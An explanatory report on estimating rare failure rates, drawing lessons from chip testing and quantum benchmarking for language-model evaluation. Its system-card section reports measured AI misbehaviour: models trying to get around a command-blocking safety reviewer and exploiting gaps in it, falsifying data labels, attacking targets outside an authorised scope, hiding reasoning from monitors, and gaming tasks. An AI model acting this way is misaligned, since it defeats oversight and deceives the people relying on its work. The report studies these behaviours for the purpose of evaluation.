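# What testing chips and quantum computers teaches about finding rare failures in neural networks

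## What is a rare failure, and why do ordinary tests miss it?

A rare failure is a specified unwanted behaviour whose probability is too low for a test of ordinary size to reveal it. Examples are a processor that gets one particular multiplication wrong and a chatbot that declines a dangerous request nearly every time but very rarely answers it. Chip makers have dealt with such failures for decades, because they sell parts by the million and can test only a tiny share of what each part may later have to do. Physicists who build quantum computers face them because a useful calculation needs so many operations that small errors accumulate. Developers of language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding agents, came to the problem last. They test a model on thousands of questions before releasing it to users who ask billions.

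To estimate the probability of a failure, we first have to define what counts as one. A chip's design does this by specifying the right output for every input. For a language model, someone has to write a definition, and a judge (a program, another model or a person) has to apply it to each output. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site that applies reliability engineering to AI, counts any shortfall from the intended function as a failure, which is too loose to give a probability. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, a yes-or-no indicator of whether an output shows one specific behaviour, such as successful instructions for making chlorine gas. The failure rate is then the probability of that behaviour per trial. We need to state what a trial is each time, because it may be a chip, a gate,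 a query or a single sampled answer.

### Defects, noise and sampled answers

A chip is a piece of silicon that holds microscopic switches, called transistors, and the wires between them. A defect is a physical flaw from manufacturing, such as a broken wire or stray metal connecting two wires. Manufacturers measure quality in defective parts per million, so one bad chip in every 10,000 shipped is 100 defective parts per million. Factory tests catch most defective chips, and engineers call the ones they miss "test escapes". Such a chip can work correctly for most of its life, because the flaw can cause an error only when a calculation uses the damaged part.

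A quantum processor computes with qubits. *A Practical Introduction to Benchmarking and Characterization of Quantum Computers* (Hashim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers make them. They take a physical system with many possible states, such as an atom, label two of those states 0 and 1, and try to confine the system to that pair. Unlike an ordinary bit, a qubit can also be in a combination of 0 and 1. A gate changes the state of one or more qubits in a set way. A program, or circuit, prepares the qubits, applies a sequence of gates and ends with a measurement, which returns a 0 or a 1 for each qubit. Noise makes a real device depart from the ideal one, and it comes chiefly from unwanted contact between the qubits and their surroundings. Measuring a combination of 0 and 1 gives a random result even on a perfect machine, so a single surprising result often doesn't show that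 anything is wrong. Engineers have to run the circuit many times and compare the frequencies of the results with theory.

A language model's results are also random, but for a different reason. The model uses a large set of numbers fixed by training, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The finished answer is a sampled output, so the same question can produce a different answer next time. The comparison with quantum measurement is this report's own, and it is limited because anyone who has the weights can compute the token probabilities directly, whereas nobody can read a qubit's state without disturbing it.

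### Where chance enters

A failure can be rare because it depends on which unit came off the production line, which input arrived, which output the system happened to produce, or when it ran. "One in a million" means something different in each case.

Chip failures are rare mostly because few chips are defective. Two chips of the same design have different flaws, and a defective chip will usually repeat its mistake when given the same input under the same conditions. At a rate of one defective part per million, the owner of the bad chip may therefore see the error every day, while the owners of the other 999,999 never will.

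An error rate of one in a million per gate spreads the risk differently, because every gate on the device has that chance of failing each time it runs. If the errors are independent, a circuit of a million gates has about a 37% chance of finishing without an error (0.999999 raised to the millionth power).

Copies of a language model share the same weights, so apart from hardware faults, whether a failure occurs doesn't depend on which copy is running. It still depends on the input and on which output is sampled, and a single failure rate mixes the two. Jones and colleagues separate them with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that an answer sampled from the model for one fixed query shows the behaviour in question. To estimate it directly, one can put the same query to the model many times and measure the share of answers that show the behaviour.

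Suppose a model fails on one in a million queries drawn at random and answered once. Every query might have an elicitation probability of one in a million, or one query in a million might have an elicitation probability of 1 and the rest zero. Counting failures among random queries gives the same rate in both cases. In the first case, a user could hardly reproduce the failure, but a tester could find it by sampling any one query millions of times. In the second, anyone who finds a bad query can trigger the failure at will and tell others about it, and a tester has to try millions of different queries to find one.

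What Jones and colleagues measured falls between these extremes. Many queries had elicitation probabilities under 1% but above zero, including jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that seemed not to work. At 1%, a user who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting the behaviour at least once. The paper also distinguishes two risks for a whole deployment. Worst-query risk is the largest elicitation probability among the n queries that users send. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of those queries, each answered once, produces the behaviour:

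1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. A million queries at one in a million each have a negligible worst-query risk and an aggregate risk of 63%.

Failure rates can change over time in all three systems. Chips age, and the noise around a qubit fluctuates. A model's weights stay fixed, but its users change their habits and its developer edits the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that rates often changed more during one model's life than from one model to the next, though edits to the system prompt complicate that comparison. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* applies the engineers' bathtub curve to AI. On this curve, the failure rate starts high, settles, and rises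 again as parts wear out. In the AI version, "wear-out" mostly means that the world no longer matches the training data. This is a change in the inputs, so it needs different remedies from a worn part.

### What a clean test rules out

Testers often find no failures, but they can still use the number of trials to put an approximate upper limit on the failure rate. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were higher than this, more than 95% of such tests would find at least one failure.

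Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, credit it to papers from 1981 and 1983 and describe it as very accurate for large n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge surgeons to remember the rule whenever a report gives a complication rate of zero, and recommend it for samples above 30.

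A test of 3,000 trials without a failure excludes only failure rates above one in 1,000. A failure with a true rate of one in a million would go unseen in the same test 99.7% of the time, and excluding it takes about three million trials without a failure. Jones and colleagues put the usual evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries, compared with billions a day in use. At a billion queries a day, a rate of one in a million means about 1,000 failures daily, and a rate of one in 1,000, which the smaller test could not exclude, means a million. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day for mid-2025, when ChatGPT had some 700 million weekly users. The daily count is presumably higher now, since OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users by the end of July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI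 Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*.

An upper limit on the failure rate is also less useful than an estimate of the rate, because two models with different rates can have the same upper limit. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further to compare secret tokens safely in code. The failure was a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. Two thousand rollouts (complete runs of the model on the task) typically showed no failure, either before or after the extra training. That gave both versions an upper limit of 0.15%, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. Settling the question by brute force took a few hundred thousand rollouts. The number of trials needed grows in inverse proportion to the failure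 rate. Estimating a rate to within roughly 10% takes about 100 observed failures, which means 100 million trials if the rate is one in a million. Other methods need fewer trials, such as forecasting from the largest elicitation probabilities in a small sample, but they all rely on further assumptions.

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a business statistics textbook, the rule of three assumes independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Language model tests can easily violate the assumption of independence. Suppose the 3,000 clean answers came from 30 queries with 100 samples each. They provide a good deal of evidence about those 30 queries, but they count as only 30 trials for estimating the share of all queries that would reliably trigger the failure. The upper limit on that share is close to 10%.

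### Zeros in a system card

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model in September, contains several zeros of this kind. Reichherzer and colleagues cite one of them as an example of measurement by brute force. It comes from a test of Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in which a second model blocks commands that it judges unsafe. OpenAI started each run just after Auto-review had blocked a command and watched for attempts to get around the block. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made such attempts in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in 0.0%.

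The text of the card doesn't give the number of rollouts for this test, so we can't set an upper limit on the true rate from Astra's zero alone, but we can work out a rough one from Sol's result. Sol went as far as exploiting gaps in the Auto-review set-up in 0.3% of cases. That takes a sample of at least about 290, because even one case in a smaller sample would round to more than 0.3%. If Astra also ran only about 290 times, its true rate could still be 1%.

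Other zeros in the card do come with a count. The limits in the last column are worked out here as 3/n.

| What did not happen | Trials | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| A flag at the highest severity in simulated coding work | 54,218 tasks | 1 in 18,000 |
| False data labels, when the prompt explained the harm they would do | 20,000 runs | 1 in 6,700 |
| A successful malicious email, counted by email | 16,600 emails | 1 in 5,500 |
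| A successful malicious email, counted by rollout | 100 rollouts | 1 in 33 |

The last two rows describe the same experiment. OpenAI ran 100 rollouts of an always-on agent built on Astra, giving it 500 emails in each, 166 of them attacks. An agent that has just flagged one suspicious email may well be warier of the next, so the 16,600 attacks are not independent trials. The right limit lies somewhere between the two rows, but the reported data don't show where.

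The data-labelling test came from Apollo Research, a laboratory that looks for deception in AI models. In the half without the explanation of harm, Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo ran Sol on the task only 100 times, which was enough because Sol falsified labels in 36 of those runs. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

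Even a large sample covers only the situations it came from. OpenAI built a test from very hard hacking exercises with a tempting target outside the permitted scope. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra in "0% of cases". The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through different simulated hacking exercises, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 samples, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute could not yet tell how much this affected its actions. OpenAI cautions in the card that a zero on its test does not show that the model would respect every boundary elsewhere.

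The upper limit also depends on how many cases the judge catches. For the 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI identified misalignment from the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. The same card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. If the judge caught only half of the worst cases, the upper limit would double to 1 in 9,000. Models may also recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Apollo found that Astra voiced this awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

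Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tried to get round these weaknesses by replaying real conversations through an unreleased model. They expected to detect a new misbehaviour in ChatGPT traffic only if its incidence was at least about 0.003%, which is what 3/n gives for 100,000 conversations. Their largest error was for a known way of gaming a task, which they call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but actual use produced 35.2. Sample size had little to do with this gap, most of which they attribute to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

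### Four patterns that defeat simple counting

Counting failures works best when trials are independent and the failure rate is constant. Engineers who test chips and quantum processors have learned to look for four patterns that violate these conditions. The accompanying language model examples are this report's own analogies.

Errors can occur together. One disturbance may affect several qubits at once, and a long run of trials without errors then provides little information about the next burst. Hashim and colleagues note that the standard model of quantum noise excludes time-correlated noise, an assumption they call "artificial but useful". Copies of a language model that check each other's work might also fail together because they share the same weights.

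Errors can spread from one part to another, as when a gate on one qubit disturbs its neighbour. A tester who checks the parts one at a time will miss this. A false statement could spread from one AI agent to the next in a similar way.

Failure rates can change over time. If a test in March finds no failures, it puts an upper bound on the failure rate at that time, but the rate may be different by June if someone retunes the qubit or edits the system prompt.

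Errors can also stay latent. A chip with a weak spot in its wiring may pass every factory test and break after a few weeks of use. The equivalent in a language model would be a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase, however many other queries the testers try.

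## How does randomized benchmarking measure small errors, and which errors does it hide?

A quantum gate's error rate is hard to measure by running the gate once, because preparing the qubit and reading it out can each go wrong more often than the gate does. A readout that is wrong one time in 100 makes it hard to detect a gate error that occurs one time in 1,000. In *Randomized Benchmarking of Quantum Gates*, Knill, Leibfried and colleagues (2007) ran long random sequences of gates and measured how the success rate fell as the sequences grew. Preparation and readout happen once per run, whatever its length, so the decline reflects the error added by each extra gate.

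### The protocol

Magesan, Gambetta and Emerson analysed the version described here, which uses Clifford gates, in *Characterizing Quantum Gates via Randomized Benchmarking* (2011). We can picture the state of a qubit as an arrow from the centre of a sphere, and a gate as a rotation of that sphere. The 24 single-qubit Clifford gates correspond to the 24 rotations that carry a cube onto itself. They form a group, which means that any two applied in a row are equivalent to a single gate in the set, and that each gate's inverse is also in the set. For a sequence of any length, a computer can therefore find a single Clifford gate that undoes it.

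1. Choose a length m and draw m Clifford gates at random.
2. Work out the one Clifford gate that undoes the whole sequence, and add it at the end.
3. Prepare a known state, such as 0, run all m + 1 gates and measure. Without errors the answer is always 0. Repeat the run to estimate the probability of success.
4. Average over many random sequences of the same length, then do the same for other lengths.
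5. Fit the averages to the curve A p^m + B.

The error per gate follows from p:

r = (d − 1)(1 − p)/d

where d = 2^n for n qubits. For one qubit with p = 0.998, r is half of 0.002, or 0.001. The trial here is one Clifford gate, and r is an average over all the gates in the group and all the states they might act on.

The constants A and B account for preparation and readout errors. The table shows this for p = 0.998, first with a perfect readout (A = 0.5, B = 0.5) and then with one that is wrong 5% of the time (A = 0.45, B = 0.5).

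| Gates in the sequence | Success, perfect readout | Success, faulty readout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 86.8% |
| 500 | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| 2,000 | 50.9% | 50.8% |

Both columns fall towards 50%, because a completely scrambled qubit still gives the right answer half the time. The faulty readout lowers the starting point, but the part above 50% shrinks by 0.2% with each gate in both, so the fit gives the same p. Magesan and colleagues show that preparation and measurement errors spoil the estimate only when they are large enough to flatten the curve completely.

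Long sequences also avoid the need for more and more trials as failures become rarer. Harper, Hincks and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical analysis of randomized benchmarking*, found that the number of random sequences needed to estimate 1 − p to within a given factor stays roughly constant as gates improve, provided the sequences get longer. They suggest comparing sequences of about four gates with sequences of about 1/(2(1 − p)) gates, which is 250 for p = 0.998. A run of 250 gates gives an error 250 chances to occur but needs only one preparation and one measurement. This works because later gates carry an early error through to the end without repairing it.

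Knill and colleagues tried an early form of randomized benchmarking on a single trapped beryllium ion. They generated four random sequences, cut each to 17 lengths between 2 and 96 gates, and made eight randomized versions of each shortened sequence. They ran each of these 544 sequences 8,160 times and measured an error of 0.00482 per randomized gate, with an uncertainty of 0.00017.

### How twirling reduces noise to one number

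A complete description of the noise takes 12 numbers for one qubit and 240 for two. Randomized benchmarking reduces these to a single number, p, through a form of averaging called twirling.

We can treat each faulty gate as a perfect gate C followed by an error Λ, and assume for now that Λ is the same every time. A sequence then applies C₁, Λ, C₂, Λ and so on. Let Dₖ be the combined effect of the first k perfect gates, so D₁ = C₁. Each later C is equivalent to undoing the previous D and then applying the new one. The sequence can therefore be regrouped into blocks that apply D, then Λ, then undo D, plus one leftover error from the final gate. The C gates are random and independent, so the D gates are too.

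Suppose the error always rotates the arrow slightly around the vertical axis. In each block, the random gate turns the sphere before the error and its inverse turns it back afterwards, so the error becomes a slight rotation around a random axis. Averaged over the group, the error has no preferred direction, so it acts as if it left the state alone with probability p and otherwise replaced it with a completely random one. Physicists call this depolarizing noise. After m blocks, the original state survives with probability p^m. A completely random state is still measured as the right one 1/d of the time, so the average success after one error is p + (1 − p)/d. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula for r.

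The Clifford group is suitable because averaging an error over its members gives exactly the same result as averaging over all of the infinitely many possible rotations.

Real errors differ from gate to gate and from moment to moment. Magesan and colleagues allow for this if the variation is weak, but they also describe an extreme case in which the method fails because the error on each gate is the exact inverse of that gate. The machine then does nothing, so every sequence returns the starting state and the benchmark gives an error of zero. No real device behaves like this, and one could easily detect such a device by applying gates that should flip the qubit and checking whether it flips.

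Their condition on weak variation was too strict to explain why real experiments produce such clean curves. Wallman (2017), in *Randomized benchmarking with gate-dependent noise*, gives an example in which half the gates add a small extra rotation that makes up 10% of the total error. In this case, the earlier analysis allows the estimate of r to be off by nine times its own value. Wallman then proved a much tighter result for noise that depends on the gate but not on time or earlier events. The average success is A p^m + B plus a correction that shrinks exponentially with m. The correction can be as large as 0.1 for a sequence of one gate and 0.01 for a sequence of two, so Wallman advises leaving the shortest sequences out of the fit. It shrinks quickly only when the gates are reasonably close to ideal, so the machine that does nothing remains an exception.

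### Mirror circuits

The standard protocol becomes impractical on large processors. Each Clifford gate is built from elementary gates, and the number required can grow with the square of the number of qubits. On a few dozen qubits, one random Clifford gate can contain so many elementary gates that little signal is left to measure. Large ordinary circuits are hard to use instead, because no conventional computer can calculate their correct output.

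A mirror circuit avoids both problems. It applies layers of simple gates and then undoes them one layer at a time in reverse order, so it needs no large final gate and has one correct output, which the tester knows in advance. An error in the first half and its reverse in the second could cancel out, so testers also insert random gates that change the expected output in a known way.

In *Featuremetric benchmarking*, Proctor, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested a 27-qubit IBM processor with randomized mirror circuits. They ran 20 circuits of each shape (number of qubits and layers), 1,024 times each. Circuits of the same shape often had significantly different success rates, so the mean for a shape is a poor guide to how any particular circuit will do.

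### What the average hides

Hashim and colleagues warn that randomized benchmarks give users some intuition about how a gate will perform in a new circuit but few guarantees. The error rate r is an average over gates, input states, sequences and runs, so very different kinds of noise can produce the same r.

One example is a consistent error, such as a gate that should leave the qubit alone but turns the arrow by about 4.4 degrees around the same axis each time. Its average error is 0.001, by the formula that Wallman uses for pure rotations. If a program applies the gate 40 times in a row, the turns add up to almost 180 degrees, and an arrow at right angles to the axis ends up pointing the opposite way. Depolarizing noise with the same average error would cause a failure only about 4% of the time after 40 gates. Twirling is designed to break up this build-up, so the benchmark gives the same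 score to a gate with either kind of error.

The results for individual sequences can reveal errors that the average hides. When average success is close to one half, depolarizing noise leaves every sequence's success rate near one half, but consistent errors push some close to 0 and others close to 1. Knill and colleagues saw far more scatter between sequences than sampling error could explain, even though the average followed a simple exponential. In their earlier attempts, the scatter had helped them find such errors. One of the largest arose because the laser light shifted the ion's energy levels, and they corrected for it.

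Rare bursts are much harder to see. Suppose a disturbance completely scrambles the qubit in one run in 10,000. With A = B = 0.5 and p = 0.998, success at m = 500 is normally 68.4%, but 50% in the disturbed runs. This lowers the average over all runs by about 0.00002. With 10,000 runs, the sampling error is about 0.005, some 250 times larger than the drop, and reducing it to the size of the drop would take about 640 million runs. Even that many runs might not help, because bursts that are as likely in short runs as in long ones lower A very slightly and leave p unchanged, just as a preparation error would. Bursts can still do a lot of damage because they may strike many qubits together.

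Time-correlated noise, in which an error depends on what happened earlier, can also produce a normal-looking curve. The twirling argument assumes there is no such dependence. Wallman cites simulations in which time-correlated or gate-dependent noise still gave roughly exponential decay, although the estimate was often off by a factor of about two. A success rate that rises again as the sequences get longer is a clear sign of time correlation, because noise that merely changes with time can alter the speed of the decay but cannot reverse it.

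A benchmark of one qubit with its neighbours idle misses crosstalk as well, so engineers also benchmark several qubits at the same time.

### Chains of tasks that return to the start

Language models also carry out long chains of steps, and small errors can build up in the same way. At one error per 1,000 steps, 39% of 500-step chains would contain at least one error. The comparisons with quantum benchmarking in the rest of this section are this report's own and don't come from the papers on language models.

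To use such a chain as a test, we need to know what the final result should be. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) uses pairs of opposite instructions, so that the right final result is the original document. A model first edits the document, for example by splitting a table by category. In a separate session, it receives the edited document and an instruction to reverse the change, such as by merging the table again. A scoring function then measures how close the result is to the original. The test covers 52 professional domains, from science to everyday tasks, and testers can join many round trips into one long workflow.

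This is close to a gate sequence with a final gate that undoes it. As in randomized benchmarking, comparing workflows of different lengths can help separate editing errors from flaws in the scoring function, because editing errors accumulate with every step while a scoring flaw affects the result once. The comparison works only if the scoring function is equally reliable for lightly and heavily damaged documents.

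Like the machine that does nothing, a model that ignores both instructions gets a perfect score, because it returns the original document. Testers can catch this by checking after the first instruction that the document has changed as they asked.

A trustworthy error rate per step is harder to get. In a gate sequence, better and worse gates mix at random within every run, so all runs of the same length face about the same total error. The steps of a workflow on one document don't mix in this way. Suppose half of all workflows never go wrong, while the other half go wrong at 2% of steps. The average error rate is 1% per step, which would suggest that 37% of workflows get through 100 steps without an error, but 57% actually would. The curve flattens as the error-prone workflows fail, so no single p describes it.

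Errors can also affect later steps. A model may notice an earlier mistake and repair it, or it may misread the next instruction because of a garbled paragraph. The exponential curve is proven for gates under the stated conditions, but for a language model it is a guess that the tester has to check.

Chains don't reduce the amount of checking needed to find failures that leave no trace in the final result. A coding agent might read a private file at step 30 and then complete the task perfectly. The judge has to examine every step to catch this, so a chain of 500 steps takes about as much checking as 500 separate trials.

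### Rewording the question

Software engineers have another way to test a program when they don't know the right output. In a metamorphic test, they run the program on two related inputs and check that the outputs are related as they should be. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for 1.234 and π − 1.234. With a language model, the simplest test of this kind is to reword a question and see whether the answer stays the same. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, so the test gives only a lower limit on the number of errors.

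*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google published in November, tests models for consistency on 544 easy questions with known answers, arranged in groups of four. One question is how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, three of the questions in each group vary the wording, objects or layout of the first. The five best of 18 models gave the right answer 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and related questions, the same five averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

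Simple compounding can produce a drop of this size. If each of four answers has an independent 97% chance of being right, all four are right 89% of the time. Like a long gate sequence, the exam makes differences between good models easier to see. But its failures are not rare, partly because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. The failures were also very uneven, with 73% of wrong answers coming from questions about visual perception.

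Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, used a language model to reword questions from six benchmarks, and other models to check that the meaning had stayed the same. They estimated each question's accessibility, the probability that a model answers it correctly given a random wording. For 55% of TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the typical model was right on some wordings of a question and wrong on others.

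Some of this variation could come from randomness in sampling answers, so a smaller experiment compared the two effects. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers to different wordings disagreed in correctness more often than repeated answers to the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, the disagreement rate was 17.2% across wordings and 6.6% across repeated answers. A tester who samples one wording many times will miss much of the variation between wordings.

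Unlike averaging noise over Clifford gates, averaging over wordings still doesn't reduce a model to a single number. Two models can each answer 80% of randomly worded questions correctly but differ in how often they get five random wordings of the same question right. A model with an accessibility of 0.8 on every question gets all five right only 33% of the time, while one that always succeeds on 80% of the questions and never on the others does so 80% of the time. Faghih and colleagues found such differences in real models. On the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B had average accessibilities within 0.1 percentage points of each other, but Llama 3 was 10 points more likely to get all five wordings right and 9.3 points less likely to get at least one right.

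### Why rewordings don't form a Clifford group

Testers can sample uniformly from the Clifford group, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to ask a question. Faghih and colleagues acknowledge that the true distribution of wordings is generally unknown, and they give equal weight to the ones they generated.

Any sequence of Clifford gates is also a Clifford operation, and it has an exact inverse. When we reword a question repeatedly, its meaning can drift a little each time, and no exact rule recovers the original. Even a single rewording may not be equivalent. In the study by Faghih and colleagues, human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 2% to 3% of the pairs they reviewed. A measured failure rate of one in 10,000 could therefore come entirely from rewordings that changed the question's meaning.

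Averaging over even perfect rewordings would not remove whatever makes one question harder than another for the model. Twirling leaves only an error's average size because Clifford gates can turn an error in one direction into an error in any other, but rewording can't turn a history question into an arithmetic question.

An example from arithmetic shows what a real counterpart would need. Suppose a program multiplies by 7 on a clock with N hours, and we want to test it at some number x. We can pick a random number s on the clock, ask the program for 7 × (x + s) and 7 × s, and subtract the second answer from the first, which gives 7 × x if both are right. Whatever x is, x + s and s are each equally likely to be any number on the clock. So if the program is wrong on a fraction q of inputs, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 2q for every x, even one on which the program always fails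 when asked directly.

This works because multiplication has an exact rule for converting a question into a random one and then recovering the original answer. We know of no such rule for the open-ended questions people ask language models, so averaging over rewordings cannot spread a model's errors evenly across questions in the same way.

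## What does gate set tomography add when the measuring instrument is itself faulty?

Randomized benchmarking keeps preparation and measurement errors out of its result, but it gives only a single average. To repair a gate, engineers need to know what it does wrong, such as turning the qubit too far or around the wrong axis. The traditional way to find out is process tomography, in which they prepare the qubit in several known states, apply the gate, measure in several known ways and solve for the gate that would produce the observed frequencies. This method assumes that the preparations and measurements are known exactly, but most machines use gates to carry them out, and those gates may be as faulty as the one being tested.

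### Why more data doesn't help

Merkel, Gambetta and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Consistent Quantum Process Tomography*, simulated a perfect gate that does nothing, with small errors in the gates used for preparation and measurement. More repetitions at first reduced the error in the estimate of the perfect gate, but it then stopped falling at a floor set by the preparation and measurement errors. A larger set of preparation gates reached the floor sooner but generally didn't lower it.

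Consistent errors, such as rotating too far every time, distorted the estimates most. If they dominate, gates with true error rates between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 would appear to have error rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000. This is probably because a small extra rotation shifts the measured frequencies in proportion to its angle, while the gate's error rate grows with the square of the angle. As gates improve, the true error rate would then fall faster than the distortion.

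Calibrating the instrument first doesn't solve the problem, because we need known states to calibrate a measurement and known measurements to calibrate a state (Nielsen, Gamble and colleagues, *Gate Set Tomography*, 2020).

### Estimating everything together

Merkel and colleagues proposed estimating all the gates at once, and a group at Sandia National Laboratories developed the version described here. *Robust, self-consistent, closed-form tomography of quantum logic gates* (Blume-Kohout, Gamble and colleagues, 2013) treats the device as a sealed box with one button that prepares the qubit, another that measures it, and one for each gate. The tester can press the buttons in any order and count the results, but can't assume that any button works as labeled.

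Extra experiments with no gate in the middle break the circle. Suppose a matrix A describes the unknown measurements, B the unknown preparations and G the gate. The experiments with the gate give a table of probabilities P = AGB, and those without it give Q = AB. Then

Q⁻¹P = B⁻¹A⁻¹AGB = B⁻¹GB

The tester still doesn't know B, but now has the gate written in the coordinates that B defines. The tester also gets the other gates, the preparation and the measurement in the same coordinates, which is enough to predict the result of any sequence of gates.

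This simple version is imprecise. Nielsen and colleagues calculate that pinning the gates down to within 0.00001 would take about 10 billion repetitions of every circuit. The full method uses longer circuits to amplify small errors:

1. Choose a few short gate sequences that turn the one available preparation into several different states, and a few more that turn the one available measurement into several different measurements.
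2. Choose short gate sequences, called germs, and repeat each one so that the total length is roughly 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 gates and so on.
3. Place each repeated germ between every pairing of a preparation sequence and a measurement sequence, and run each circuit many times.
4. Search for the set of operations under which the observed counts are most probable.

Gate set tomography uses the build-up of consistent errors that randomized benchmarking breaks up. An extra turn of θ per gate becomes pθ after p repetitions, so measuring the total to within ε gives θ to within ε/p. Shorter repetitions are also necessary, because an extra turn of 11.25 degrees adds up to a full circle after 32 gates and can't be detected at that length. Some errors, such as a tilt in the axis of rotation, build up only when the repeated sequence, called a germ, includes other gates as well.

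In step 4, a computer multiplies the matrices for each circuit s to predict the probability pₛ of reading a 1. If nₛ of N runs gave a 1, the likelihood of all the data is the product over circuits of

pₛ^nₛ (1 − pₛ)^(N − nₛ)

The computer adjusts its estimates of the preparation, the gates and the measurement together until this product is as large as possible. It starts from the simple estimate because a search from a poor starting point can get stuck on a wrong answer.

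### Different descriptions of the same machine

Some questions about a machine can't be answered by experiments that use only its own operations. Suppose one machine prepares the wrong state in 2% of runs but reads out perfectly, while another prepares the state perfectly but misreads 2% of results. If the gates only rotate or scramble the qubit, every circuit gives the same frequencies on both machines, so no such experiment can tell them apart.

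Physicists call this gauge freedom. We can take any invertible matrix M and replace the preparation ρ by Mρ, each gate G by MGM⁻¹ and the measurement E by EM⁻¹. In every circuit, each M⁻¹ then meets an M and cancels:

(EM⁻¹)(MGM⁻¹)(Mρ) = EGρ

Rotating all our axes is one such change. It can alter the description of every gate without altering the data they predict. Analysts therefore fit the data first and then choose the equivalent description closest to the intended gates. This choice partly determines the error rate quoted for a single gate, but it doesn't affect the predictions for whole circuits.

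### When no fixed set of gates fits

Gate set tomography assumes that each button does the same thing every time. Nielsen and colleagues test this by comparing the fit with an unrestricted model that gives each circuit its own probability. The unrestricted model always fits at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. If k is the number of extra ones, and L and L_max are the likelihoods of the two fits, then 2(log L_max − log L) should be close to k, with a standard deviation of √(2k). The misfit is the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds k:

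N_σ = [2(log L_max − log L) − k] / √(2k)

A large value means something outside the model affected the results. The qubit may have drifted, leaked into a state other than 0 or 1, or been influenced by earlier gates. Identifying drift requires time-resolved tests, which track when each result occurred.

N_σ measures the strength of the evidence for a misfit, so it grows with the number of runs even if the machine stays the same. *Wildcard error* (Blume-Kohout, Rudinger and colleagues, 2020) measures the size of the misfit by loosening the model's predictions just enough to fit the data. If the model predicts that 30% of runs will output 1 and the circuit has a wildcard error of 2%, any frequency from 28% to 32% counts as a fit. A circuit's wildcard error is the sum of the allowances for its operations, and the analyst looks for the smallest allowances that make the model fit the data.

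They applied this to two sets of data from a trapped-ion qubit. The earlier set had a misfit of more than 30 standard deviations. For the idle operation, which should leave the qubit unchanged, the wildcard error was 0.005 and the modelled error 0.007, so the model missed a large part of the error. The later set still had a misfit of about 6 standard deviations, which is overwhelming evidence that something lay outside the model, but its wildcard errors were at most 0.000002, compared with modelled errors of at least 0.00007. *Experimental Characterization of Crosstalk Errors with Simultaneous Gate Set Tomography* (2021), a study that ran the method on neighbouring qubits at the same time, gives the rule of thumb that a model should probably be discarded if the wildcard error is as large as the modelled error.

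Wildcard error can also be too low. In a simulation by Blume-Kohout and colleagues, two gates leaked at rates of 0.0001 and 0.0003, but their wildcard errors were only 0.000011 and 0.00011. Ordinary gate errors in the fitted model imitated part of the leakage, and the circuits weren't designed to maximize sensitivity to leakage.

### Testing an error-corrected qubit

Quantum error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over several physical qubits, so that the machine can detect and undo some errors. In *Logical Gate Set Tomography*, Wysocki, Gonzalez De Mendoza and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that remain after correction. They encoded one logical qubit in seven of the 20 physical qubits on Quantinuum's H1-1 processor, and treated each logical gate, including its round of error correction, as a single operation.

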